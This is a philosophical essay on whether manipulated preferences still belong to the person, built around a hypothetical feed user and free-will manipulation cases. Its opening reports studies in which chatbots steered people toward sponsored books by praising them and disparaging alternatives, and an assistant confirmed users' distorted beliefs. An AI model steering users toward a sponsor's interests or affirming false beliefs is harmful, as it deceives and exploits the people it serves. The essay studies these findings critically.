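The indifference account fits this case unusually clearly because the sponsored books were chosen at random, so nothing about a book or its reader explains why the chatbot promoted it. The chatbots rarely fabricated claims outright. They praised the sponsored books and gave the others flat descriptions or needless warnings. Disparaging the alternatives was the tactic most closely associated with success. Many readers would feel tricked by this even if every sentence were true.

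The results for the warning and labels pose a problem for the view that manipulation has to be hidden. The warning and labels made no statistically clear difference to what people chose, and the chatbot behaved in almost the same way. Susser and colleagues could reply that a label tells people that a book is sponsored but not how the chatbot is steering the conversation. A more explicit disclosure may do better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that the AI intended to persuade them reduced its effect by about 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, but a label identifying it as an AI did not make them more alert to persuasion.

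Between 30 and 39 per cent of participants kept their book at first, with no clear difference between conditions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction, and that most people stood by their choices even after the explanation. This conclusion is too generous, because about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. Few wanted their book very much, however they had come to choose it. After the explanation, the share keeping a book fell by five points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept one changed their minds. These figures also include people who had chosen unsponsored books.

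More importantly, nobody could exchange the book for a different one. Suppose a reader learns that the chatbot talked her out of a novel she would have loved. She may still take the sponsored thriller over a dollar, but she has not endorsed choosing it over the novel, which is the choice the chatbot influenced.

Other recent studies measure people's reactions to the influence more than their reactions to its results. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who had received manipulative advice from an AI rated it as less accurate and more biased after researchers explained what had happened. They could judge the advice this way and still want what it had led them to want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with an AI assistant. Some users who sent messages it had drafted to people close to them later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me".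 Most of those who acted on distorted beliefs that the assistant had confirmed kept believing them. The method could detect regret only if a user expressed it in the same conversation, so some of these people may have changed their minds afterwards.

Most of them apparently did not recognize the distortion, so their continued belief is also not an endorsement made with knowledge of its cause. A proper test of Mira's craving would let a want develop over weeks, explain to people how it had developed, and give them time and real alternatives before asking what they wanted. Kirk and colleagues ran their experiment over weeks, and Salvi and colleagues gave participants an explanation, but no experiment described here did both.

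## Whether a manipulated preference is still the person's own

Suppose researchers ran that experiment with Mira and she still wanted the clips at the end of it. Some people would say that her answer doesn't matter, because the feed manipulated her into giving it. Written out, their argument is:

1. The feed's influence on Mira was manipulative.
2. If manipulation produced a preference, others need not treat that preference as the person's own.
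3. So others need not treat Mira's craving for the clips as her own.

The second line could be called the taint premise, since it treats a preference as tainted by how it arose. No definition of manipulation can supply this premise, and critics of feeds usually take it for granted.

### The analogy with consent

The best support for the taint premise comes from how manipulation affects consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, medical ethicists widely believe that a patient's consent to an operation is invalid if someone manipulated her into giving it. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, explains why consent matters by appealing to the value of autonomy, though he concedes that no explanation can go very deep. If manipulation damages autonomy enough to invalidate consent, perhaps it can also invalidate a preference.

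But consent and preference serve different purposes. By consenting, a patient permits a surgeon to do something that would otherwise wrong her. If he frightened her into signing by inventing risks, he had no permission when he operated, and nothing she feels afterwards can change that. Other people consult her preferences to find out what would suit her, but a preference doesn't give them permission to do anything, and her reasons for it can change. Suppose the operation cures her limp and she takes up hill walking. The surgeon still operated without valid consent, but it would be foolish to refuse her walking boots because her love of the hills began with his deception.

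The analogy is much closer when someone treats a preference as permission. If the company answers complaints about the clips by saying that Mira wants them, it is treating her craving as consent to what it does to her. It can hardly justify that if its own manipulation produced the craving. Her friend isn't asking to be excused for anything, so he may still have reason to send her a funny clip.

### Injustice in the history of a preference

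Klenk's separate account of the target's side does not rely on consent or autonomy. It says that an injustice has to explain the target's belief, desire or action in the right way. Othello's jealousy is manipulated because Iago violated his right to the truth by lying to him. If a bad dream had made Othello jealous, he might still have killed Desdemona, but he would not have been manipulated. The injustice can be trivial, as in some flirting, and does not have to be intentional.

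Klenk explains "in the right way" with a case from Enoch. Kidnappers lock a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She plays to pass the time and develops a passion for it. A terrible injustice caused that passion, but Klenk denies that it is manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice. For example, she would presumably have developed it if she had been snowed in with a piano.

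He contrasts such cases with adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they cannot have, like the fox who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in India who came to see abuse as a normal part of marriage after suffering it for years. Her view cannot be explained without the injustice, because the abuse is what she adjusted to.

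On this account, Mira's wish for the backpack is manipulated if people have a right not to receive false numbers. Klenk also regards indifference to someone's reasons as a minor injustice, so the feed may have wronged her slightly even when it chose gamelan. But she would have come to love the music just as much if a considerate teacher had chosen the same recordings. In this she is like the woman with the piano. That teacher would not have given her hours of two-star clips, so in that case the injustice does help explain the craving.

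These results fit the friend's judgments well. The account is less convincing about objects that merely obstruct people. Klenk discusses a city whose low underpasses keep some residents from reaching a public beach, and concludes that its architecture manipulates them. It seems more accurate to say they have lost an option, since they could want to go to the beach as much as ever.

Even where the account works, it does not establish the taint premise. Klenk allows that manipulated behaviour can be fully autonomous. A nudge that stops him from booking a transatlantic flight may manipulate him while serving his own aim of living carbon-neutrally. He might object to the nudge, but a travel agent would be wrong to infer that he really wants to fly.

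### Whether the desire fits the person now

Theories of autonomy address ownership more directly. The most influential, according to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), is Harry Frankfurt's. He observed that people have desires about their own desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. On his view, a desire is a person's own if she wants to have it, wants it to lead her to act, and has no higher-order aversion to wanting this. Such theories are called structural because they make ownership depend on how a person's desires fit together at a given time, not on where the desires came from.

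Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to recommendation algorithms. He treats authenticity as having several dimensions, including "volitional alignment", or acting on desires that one reflectively endorses. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire, because she truly wants to paint. Brown argues that feeds undermine volitional alignment by design, since they rely on clicks and viewing times, which are poor evidence of what people want to want.

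He supports this with an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept them through the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. People who limit themselves this way apparently do not endorse all their scrolling, though the experiment covered phone use in general and did not isolate the effect of ranking algorithms.

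Mira's love of gamelan easily passes Frankfurt's test. Her craving for the clips is harder to classify, because her two-star rating doesn't show that she wishes she didn't want them. If she sets a limit at eleven o'clock, the craving she still feels at half past is not her own in Frankfurt's sense. But the craving may be her own if she shrugs and says that everyone needs a bad habit.

Mira's wish for the backpack also passes Frankfurt's test. She wants it, is glad to want it, and has no second thoughts, because she believes the number on the counter. Frankfurt could accept this and say that the wish is hers but misinformed. Still, a structural theory cannot fully explain her friend's concern, since the false counter matters to him whether or not the wish is hers.

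Brown's other dimension of authenticity, self-understanding, partly fills this gap. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim living abroad, whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she sees more of her progressive friends and less of her relatives. But the feed may have chosen the posts because of her London neighbourhood. Although Farah wholeheartedly endorses her new resolution, she adopted it to overcome a side of herself that may not exist.

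### How the desire arose

A deeper objection to structural theories comes from Mele's case of Beth, a professor whose dean has her brainwashed into working harder, with her colleague Ann as the model. Ann devotes herself to philosophy because of values she developed over her own life. After the brainwashing, Beth has the same values, reflects on them, and endorses them just as fully. On Frankfurt's theory, the two women's desires are equally their own. Most people feel that Beth's desires are not her own, and they would probably feel the same if a freak accident had rearranged her brain. Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, describes this as a general objection to accounts on which freedom depends only on a person's psychology when she acts. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. He held that if someone identifies with her desires, it makes no difference how she came by them.

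The philosopher John Christman responded to such cases by considering how a desire developed. On his conditions, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. She must also be minimally rational and not deceive herself, and her reflection must not have been inhibited. Beth probably fails these conditions, because she would likely have resisted the brainwashers had she been aware of them.

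| Preference | Does she endorse it now (Frankfurt)? | Would she have resisted its development (Christman)? |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's love of gamelan | Yes | No |
| Mira's craving for the clips | Unclear; no, if she sets a limit | Probably |
| Mira's wish for the backpack | Yes | Yes, on learning how the counter worked |
| The customer's wish for the supplement | Yes | Yes, on learning of the fraud |
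| The student's love of geology | Yes | Perhaps, out of annoyance with her teacher |

Christman's test works better than Frankfurt's in the backpack case and at least as well in the clips case. It also gives a sensible result in the supplement case, even though the friend who recommended the supplement didn't manipulate anyone, which suggests that the test detects something other than manipulation.

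The geology example is a difficult case. If the student had noticed that her teacher was manipulating her, she might have dropped the class on principle and never taken up geology. From that we would learn about her pride at eighteen but hardly anything about whether she loves geology now. Christman recognized this difficulty, noting that someone may love being able to play the piano but hate how she learned. He also worried that what a person would have done in an imagined situation can depend on irrelevant accidents, such as her mood that day.

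Christman later shifted the emphasis of his account from resistance to alienation, and Quante (2012) examines this version in *Autonomous by default*. The test is now whether the student feels estranged from her love of geology when she reflects on how she came to have it. This is an improvement, because she can be furious with her teacher without feeling estranged from the subject.

What happens after a desire first appears also seems relevant. Weimer (2014) explains in *Autonomy and History* that many theorists require a desire to have the right history, usually meaning the right origins, though Mikhail Valdman has proposed a different kind of historical theory. According to *Beyond History*, Mele thinks full autonomy also depends on whether a person is autonomous in continuing to have a desire and in how much it influences what she does. Mira could probably give up gamelan if it bored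 her. She may have much less control over whether she keeps craving the clips, and that would count against the craving being her own even if she had developed it by accident.

### Benign manipulation and good tastes

Sarah Buss challenges the link between manipulation and autonomy altogether. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of her argument, a manipulator does not take away his target's power to choose, and usually depends on it. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, because people manipulate one another constantly, often harmlessly and sometimes to good effect. Her main example is courtship. If she is right, Graff's view that online influence wrongs people by putting their autonomy at risk also faces a problem.

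Buss's point about choice doesn't help much in the backpack case. Mira did choose the backpack, but she wanted a good bag, and the false number made her less able to get one. The encyclopedia plausibly suggests that losing the ability to achieve one's own ends is a loss of autonomy of some kind.

The point about courtship is stronger. A man who hopes a colleague will fall in love with him may stage a chance meeting, hide a dull hobby, and wait a day before answering her messages. If they have then been happily married for ten years, nobody doubts that her love is her own. One could reply that manipulation is not wrongful if it is of a kind an autonomous person would accept. That may save the claim that wrongful manipulation undermines autonomy, but the taint premise covers all manipulation, so it is false as stated.

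Another of the encyclopedia's cases shows that manipulation can protect a person's considered preference. A woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Reasoning with her might have been better, and the friend may have briefly reduced her autonomy. Still, it would be perverse for a housing officer to discount her wish to live elsewhere because the friend's tactics had helped sustain it.

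Tastes provide simpler counterexamples. Suppose an aunt gets her nephew to his first cello lesson by lying that his favourite footballer plays the cello. When he learns the truth at fourteen, he laughs, having played Bach for three years by then. The lie explains why he began, but he keeps playing for the music. The basis of a belief can change in the same way, as when someone accepts a rumour from an unreliable neighbour and later sees for himself that it is true.

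The cello example suggests that the taint premise should concern what sustains a preference now rather than what started it. A preference would then lose standing to the extent that it still depends on what was wrong with the influence. The boy's love of the cello no longer depends on the footballer, but Mira's wish for the backpack still depends on the counter.

People are good at finding reasons for what they already have. If Mira buys the bag and then discovers how much she likes the zips, the zips may be good, or she may be consoling herself for the price. It would help to know whether she thinks as highly of equally good zips on a bag she didn't buy.

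### Rights, and what the influence did to the preference

Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinctive wrong. On her Reductive View, as Parmer (2024) presents it in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, influencing someone's practical reasoning other than by giving them more reasons is wrong only when, and because, it infringes another right they have against interference. In her own summary, reprinted by Soziopolis, Gibert adds that these are not rights against being prevented from acting autonomously.

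Her argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse and seems to do nothing wrong. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, to get him to take foolish shots. A lawyer picks a charming family man as an expert witness. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, because he will pay more for a sweater after seeing the price of a suit.

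Parmer objects that the ethics of such tactics is in dispute, and that the conventions of competition may excuse tactics on a basketball court that would be wrong elsewhere. He also discusses Molly, who wants to date Tom. She truthfully tells Tom, who isn't tall, that her friend Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue. Gibert argues that this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this explanation ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of which such rights people have.

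Parmer's complaint is fair, but a test of preferences does not depend on who is right in this dispute, because infringing someone's rights is different from giving them an unreliable preference. If Gibert is right about the saleswoman, she infringed none of the customer's rights. But the price he is willing to pay is a poor measure of how much he wants a sweater, since it would have been lower if he had walked round the shop in the other direction. The kidnappers violated nearly every right their prisoner had, yet her passion for the piano is a reliable preference.

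In a 2022 essay quoted in the encyclopedia, Barnhill says that for many purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying which feature of an influence prompted the charge and asking whether that sort of influence is a problem. Someone judging a preference can also ask what that feature did to the preference.

Mira's friend already knows how each feature of the feed affected her. The counter gave her a wish that rests on a false belief, and the spacing of the clips gave her an excessive craving. Placing the first gamelan recording high in the feed only gave her a first hearing. Her friend can act on each of these facts without deciding whether the feed manipulated her.

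The label may still be useful when he knows little else. If he learns only that someone like Iago recommended a restaurant to her, he has a reason to read the reviews before booking a table. This supports a much weaker taint premise, that manipulation is a reason to check a preference. What he finds can then cancel that reason completely.

### When the influence also changed her standards

Checking whether a preference is the person's own usually means asking them, which creates the same difficulty for the structural theories and most of the historical ones. If the videos about busy people needing to switch off had persuaded Mira that she needs two hours of clips a night, she would endorse her craving and see nothing to resist in how it developed. Her approval would be weak evidence that the craving is her own, because both came from the same source.

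Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is autonomous, because indoctrination and manipulation may have produced those desires too. Hyun therefore requires a person to have authentic values, which by definition have a history free of coercion and manipulation. This requirement blocks the regress, but it cannot be used to defend the taint premise because it already assumes that manipulation makes values inauthentic. Applying it also requires first settling which influences are manipulative.

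The difficulty extends to Mira's music. Three months ago she could not hear the interlocking parts in gamelan, and the feed partly trained the ear she now judges it with. If approval by altered standards never counted, nobody could vouch for any acquired taste. But she can check her ear without relying on the feed. She can tell when a player comes in late. She enjoys recordings the feed never showed her, and people who learned the music in Java notice the same things in them. Her belief that she needs two hours of clips could in principle pass similar checks, for example if she slept well and felt rested, but it fails them if she is exhausted every morning.

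One way to avoid the altered standards is to consult the person as she was before the influence. Three months ago, Mira would probably have been dismayed by the clips. But she would not have asked for gamelan either, and the nephew would have turned down the cello. Earlier standards are free only of this particular influence, and they may be less informed.

Brown's discussion of Ellie House shows a drawback of deferring to an earlier self. House, a BBC journalist, realized that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown points out that someone who had given a recommender exact instructions might have missed the series that prompted House to reconsider. An earlier self may be a better judge of methods than of results. Before installing the app, Mira could sensibly have welcomed unfamiliar music and refused anything designed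 to keep her awake, without knowing which tastes she would end up with.

Another answer is to tell the person everything and then ask what they prefer, as Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions would require. Two of Nussbaum's other examples, which Klenk also cites, suggest when this is likely to help. Severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh did not regard themselves as malnourished until a government programme tried to raise their awareness. They mainly lacked knowledge of how healthy people fare. Jayamma, a factory worker, earned less than the men for more demanding work and accepted this because she knew she could not change it. She seems to have needed something other than information about pay, which would have told her little that was new. She might have judged her situation differently if another employer had offered her equal wages.

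Mira could likewise learn all about irregular rewards and still think that two hours of clips are what a busy person needs. Disclosure would help more if it covered the videos that gave her this idea and why the feed selected them. Even then, she would judge the explanation by her current standards.

A third possibility is to ask Mira after a period without the clips. This suits her case because a craving maintained by irregular rewards should weaken when the rewards stop. A month away from the app would also give her experience of evenings without it, which no explanation can supply. The first week would be a bad time to ask, since she might miss the clips more than ever.

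Absence can mislead in other ways. People who move abroad sometimes stop missing old friends, but this does not prove that the friendships were never real. A taste for difficult music may also fade without practice. The belief that busy people need to switch off, on the other hand, could easily outlast the month because it does not need new clips to sustain it. Other people could also influence Mira during the month. If she spent it with a sister who despises phones, she might come back with her sister's opinions.

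Because the three answers have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence. Suppose Mira set a limit before the habit took hold, understands how the feed spaced the clips, and is glad to be rid of them after a month without them. Her friend can then suggest doing something else this evening, even if she reaches for her phone while he is speaking. But if she comes back after the month, knows exactly how the clips hooked her, watches three, laughs, and is in bed by eleven, he has no good reason to tell her that she doesn't really like them.

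## Whether the influencer's own objective matters when the effect is the same

Mira's friend checked her craving by asking how she felt after a month away. That check didn't depend on why the feed had shown her the clips, but many critics of feeds think the reason matters. They object that the feed picked videos to keep her watching, never for her sake, and that this alone makes the resulting preference suspect. Finding out whether the objective matters requires varying it while keeping everything else the same.

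### One sequence from three sources

Suppose Mira watches forty gamelan recordings in a certain order, on certain evenings, and ends up loving the music. In one version, an optimizer chose the recordings because it predicted she would watch them for a long time. In another, a faulty program drew them at random from an archive and happened to produce the same sequence. In a third, a friend with access to her account chose the same sequence because he hoped she would enjoy it. In every version, Mira assumes the app is working as usual, so her beliefs about the source are the same.

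She hears the interlocking parts equally well in all three versions, so it would be odd to buy her concert tickets in one and refuse to in another. The influencer's objective also makes no difference when the result is worse. If the forty items are short clips, with a very funny one at irregular intervals, she comes to crave them more than she thinks they are worth, and the gap is just as large if her friend chose them out of affection.

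Still, many people will feel that a preference shaped by an optimizer differs in some way from the same preference produced by chance. Philosophers of free will have long argued about a similar feeling, using cases that differ mainly in whether somebody planned the result.

### Chuck, Sally and the storm

In one of Mele's cases, Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he enjoyed torturing animals but was not wholehearted about it, so he freely and successfully set out to become so. He stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until a team of psychologists erases her values while she sleeps and implants Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she reflects, finds that it fits everything she now values, and kills him. Chuck and Sally have similar values and reason equally well when they act, yet many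 people hold him responsible and not her.

De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, compare two kinds of explanation. On bypassing views, Sally is not responsible because her new values did not come about through her own capacities to assess and endorse values. On manipulator-focused views, she is not responsible, or is less so, because she was subject to someone else's will. One can test these views by replacing the manipulator with a natural force. Natalie is as sweet as Sally used to be, until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her in the same way overnight, and she kills her neighbour. Many people think Natalie is not responsible either. If they are right, Sally's excuse does not depend on the psychologists' intentions.

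Manipulator-focused views do better with another of Mele's cases. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will think the matter over and bring the event about. Nothing bypasses Ernie's capacities, but many people think he is less responsible than Bernie, an otherwise identical man whose zygote arose in the ordinary way.

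De Marco and Cyr concede that every existing view has some counterintuitive results, but they find a wider variety of cases that favour bypassing views. In one, psychologists mean to manipulate Hallie but go to the wrong address and change Sally instead. Nobody intended Sally to kill anyone, so a view that excuses people only for what a manipulator intended cannot excuse her. In another, a novice neurosurgeon gives his first patient murderous values by pure luck, then fails badly with later patients. It is hard to believe that either accident makes the victim more responsible.

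*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) tested such intuitions in seven experiments. In one story, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he deliberately knocks a table into a man called Cedric, who dies. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Participants generally held the killer in such stories less responsible when someone had manipulated him. They judged him less responsible if the manipulator intended to influence him or intended to bring about the death, but bypassing his normal mental states reduced their judgments of his responsibility most. On average, they denied that he was responsible only when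 those states were bypassed.

De Marco and Cyr point out that the two stories differ in more than the presence of a manipulator, since the drug changes the businessman far more than hot coffee does. In the two experiments where the first person's intentions lowered the second person's responsibility without any bypassing, the second person's intentions also lowered the first person's by about as much, although the second person could not have influenced what the first had already done. This makes the effect of intentions look less special, because people may partly be dividing responsibility between everyone who intended the death. Preferences do not divide up in this way, so Mira's love of gamelan is no weaker because somebody else also wanted her to have it.

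### What carries over to preferences

Whether someone is to blame for an action is a different question from whether others should serve the preference behind it, and Mele's case of Carl shows that the answers can differ. Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks for six months, but a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give him a resistible urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5 per cent of the time. Mele thinks it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether his urges come from the manipulator or arise in the normal way. But a friend who knew about the promise would have good reason not to bring him crisps, whichever way the urge arose.

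Ernie's case supports the opposite conclusion. Everything he wants traces back to Diana's plan, including his taste in food and his choice of friends. Even if this makes him less responsible for what he does, someone who discounted every preference that came from her objective would have none left to consult when choosing him a present.

The scale of the influence also differs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes ordinary manipulation from the "global" kind in the free-will literature, which replaces most or all of a person's beliefs and desires. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets out Mele's demanding conditions for excusing someone. Her old values must for years have ruled out even a desire to do what she did, and a sudden change that bypassed her control must have transformed them so thoroughly that nothing in her old values could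 still lead her to act otherwise. Mira's feed gave her a craving over three months and left most of her values alone, so she can still give the clips two stars. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that direct manipulation by another agent is so unlike impersonal causation that its victim does not even act intentionally. That may be true of someone whose brain is under a neuroscientist's control, but Mira opens the app intentionally.

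The method of the free-will debate applies here better than its conclusions do. If a storm, rather than the feed, had given Mira the same craving, her friend would have the same doubts about it. People who think the feed's objective also matters need to explain what it adds.

### Selection, adaptation and control

One explanation is that the optimizer selected the clips because they exploited her. A random program may produce irregular rewards by chance, but an optimizer can select them because they work, which would satisfy the explanatory condition for manipulation. This seems to make the craving something done to her rather than something that merely happened.

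The objection is that selection explains only how the clips reached her screen, and that they affected her in the same way in every version. A man who eats poisonous mushrooms has the same symptoms whether a rival served them on purpose or he picked them by mistake. The police need to know which happened. The doctor may ask too, but only because the answer could help identify the mushroom.

Another explanation concerns what would have happened if Mira had resisted. The philosopher Gideon Yaffe, whose view De Marco and Cyr discuss, imagines a prisoner whose captor keeps him in a dark room from early childhood to make him docile towards a monarch. A second person undergoes the same confinement and conditioning by bad luck. If the prisoner had begun to think rebelliously, his captor would have put him back on course, whereas the second person would have strayed. Yaffe says that "fewer lives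 are available" to the prisoner. Yaffe does not think that tracking and correcting someone in this way requires an intention, so his idea could apply to software.

It applies to Mira's feed with a qualification. If she had tired of one comedian, the feed would have tried another, and if she had ignored the clips altogether, it would have tried something else. The feed tracked her watching, and would have stopped promoting any taste that no longer kept her watching. It would therefore not have acted to preserve her love of gamelan if she had resisted it.

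A system's readiness to defend a preference may not matter if it never had to. In a well-known type of case from Frankfurt, a neuroscientist monitors a man's brain and stands ready to make him choose a certain way. The man makes that choice unaided, and seems fully responsible although he could not have chosen otherwise. Conversely, if Sally's psychologists had died straight after the operation, nobody could have corrected her later, but she would seem no more responsible for the murder. Good teachers also adapt when pupils resist, trying one explanation after another, and their persistence does not discredit what the pupils come to enjoy. But adaptation does change how much Mira's friend can infer from her behaviour. If the feed responds to every attempt to stop with a more tempting clip, her continued watching is poor evidence that she doesn't want to stop.

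The objective might also matter because it puts Mira under someone else's control. *Freedom and Indoctrination* (Garnett 2015) describes a kind of freedom that consists in not being subject to "foreign wills". An influencer's will is not foreign if the person could understand the influencer's intention and means, and would not reject the intention if she knew of it. A smoker who hires a hypnotist therefore remains free, even though hypnosis is not a rational means of influence. A religious fundamentalist who is forced to listen to sound arguments for atheism does not remain free if she cares more about keeping her faith than about following the evidence.

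For Garnett, the degree of subjection depends on how strongly the person would reject the intention, how much the influence raises the chance that she will do as intended, and how specific the intention is. The random program has no will, and Mira would probably welcome her friend's intention. The optimizer is harder to classify. If it has no will either, the only will involved is the company's, and the company had only the general intention that people watch for longer. The company may have made longer viewing very likely, but it left open whether Mira would come to like gamelan, cookery or chess.

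Suppose a more controlling company had chosen gamelan for her in advance, by means she would have rejected. Garnett would say that she had lost something valuable, since independence from other people's control is part of a good life. But that loss need not make her taste defective. A daughter whose domineering parents planned every hour of her childhood may have had too little independence and still love the violin they chose. Garnett holds that even moral responsibility does not require this kind of independence, and it is hard to see why a taste in music should.

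### The objective as evidence about the means

The doctor's reason for asking about the mushrooms suggests a better argument. People who hope Mira will enjoy something tend to use different means from systems that maximize how much she watches, so knowing the source can help her friend guess how she was influenced.

Call a preference robust if the person still endorses it after learning how it arose and having time to reflect. Suppose 80 preferences came from friends and 80 from optimizers. Each arose either because the person experienced what was good about something or because irregular rewards made them crave it.

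| Means | From friends | Robust | From optimizers | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of what is good in it | 60 | 54 | 30 | 27 |
| Irregular rewards | 20 | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |

If Mira's friend knows only that she has one of these 160 preferences, the chance that it is robust is 88 in 160, or 55 per cent. The chance falls to 40 per cent if he learns that it came from an optimizer, and rises to 70 per cent if he learns that it came from a friend. The source is therefore informative, and he would be sensible to ask more questions about an optimizer's results.

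Now suppose he learns that irregular rewards produced it. The chance is then 10 per cent for either source, because 2 of 20 and 5 of 50 are the same proportion. If he learns instead that she experienced what was good in the thing, it is 90 per cent for either. In symbols,

P(robust | means, source) = P(robust | means)

Once he knows the means, the influencer's objective adds nothing. It mattered only because optimizers in this example used irregular rewards for 50 of the 80 preferences they shaped, while friends used them for only 20.

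The best objection is that nobody ever knows the means of influence that completely. "Irregular rewards" describes both a friend who sends a funny clip now and then and a system that has compared thousands of schedules and kept the most gripping one. If the gripping schedules leave fewer robust preferences, knowing the source is still useful until the description of the means includes the schedule. Outsiders therefore have a good reason to keep asking about objectives, but this doesn't give the objective any weight of its own, since a full description of the schedule would still make it redundant.

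The figures would also be hard to collect. A system that changed people's standards along with their tastes would score well on robustness, because its users would approve of the changes. "Optimizer" is a broad category, and a feed that scores videos by users' judgments a month later might do better than many friends.

The way a sequence was chosen can also be evidence for Mira herself. Suppose she watches forty videos of a coastal town, sees sunshine in every one, and wants to move there. If a program drew the videos at random from footage of the whole year, they are strong evidence that the town is sunny. If an optimizer chose them because sunshine holds people's attention, they are weak evidence, since it would have left out the rain. The videos and her desire are the same in both cases, but her desire has a better basis in the random one. This difference doesn't count against the optimizer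 in particular, because a friend who hoped she would enjoy the videos might have left out the rain too. Once she has looked up the town's rainfall, she can ignore how the videos were chosen.

### The honest but self-interested seller

Suppose a cheesemonger gives out free samples only because they increase his sales. A customer tries a strong, runny cheese, dislikes it, tries it again the following week, and comes to love it. A cheesemonger down the road gives out the same samples because he wants people to discover good cheese, and they would have had the same effect on her. The two men deserve different opinions, but a guest choosing cheese for the customer's dinner has the same reason to bring this one whichever shop she went to.

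Gorin might well say that the first cheesemonger manipulates his customers if he would have used any trick that sold as much cheese. But a customer's preference is based on how the cheese tastes to her.

A cheesemonger's motives matter more when a customer relies on his word. If she wants a cheese she hasn't tried because he told her it was the best in the shop, she should care that it also has the highest profit margin. He may still be right, but the margin gives her less reason to believe him. It also matters which samples he doesn't offer. If he never lets her try a cheaper cheese that she would like more, she may love the runny one he gave her and still be wrong to prefer it to everything else in the shop.

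People also often value things partly for the thought behind them, which makes that thought one of their reasons. If Mira treasures a playlist because she thinks her friend made it for her, learning that an optimizer made it would remove much of what she valued, even if every song stayed the same. She had no such belief in the three-source comparison.

Sometimes a system's objective happens to match the user's interests. Imagine a music school whose app scores highest when pupils are still playing happily after five years. That objective is a reason to expect the app to use better means than a feed scored on minutes of use. But the app could still keep pupils playing by making them feel guilty about missed days, and some of them might tell the school that they were happy. Unsuitable means can also lead to a choice that suits the person. In one of Gorin's examples, a doctor words the risks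 so that a severely depressed patient chooses what her own considered judgment favours.

The app's objective may also stop matching its users' interests. If the school sells the app to a company that measures success by minutes of use, users have good reason to be warier of its next recommendation, but a pupil who already loves the cello has no reason to love it less.

### A wrong to the person or a defect in the preference

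The optimizer's involvement probably seems to matter largely because we sense that someone has wronged Mira, and that may be true. A company that kept a schedule of rewards because people found it hard to stop watching may owe her an apology, but nobody owes her one if a faulty program produced the same schedule by chance. If her friend chose the clips, he was at worst thoughtless.

The objective may also affect who is entitled to appeal to the preference. *Manipulation and Moral Standing* starts from the observation that it seems counterintuitive for manipulators to blame the people they have manipulated. One explanation is that the victims are responsible, but the manipulators have lost the moral standing to blame them. The paper argues that this explanation fails for philosophers who think responsibility is compatible with determinism. Lost standing may still apply to preferences, since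 it would explain why the company cannot defend the feed by citing Mira's craving, although her friend can take the same craving into account.

A wrong and a defect also call for different remedies. If the company apologizes and pays Mira compensation, she may have no further complaint against it but still reach for her phone at every pause in the day. A month without the clips might rid her of the craving, but the company would still owe her an apology.
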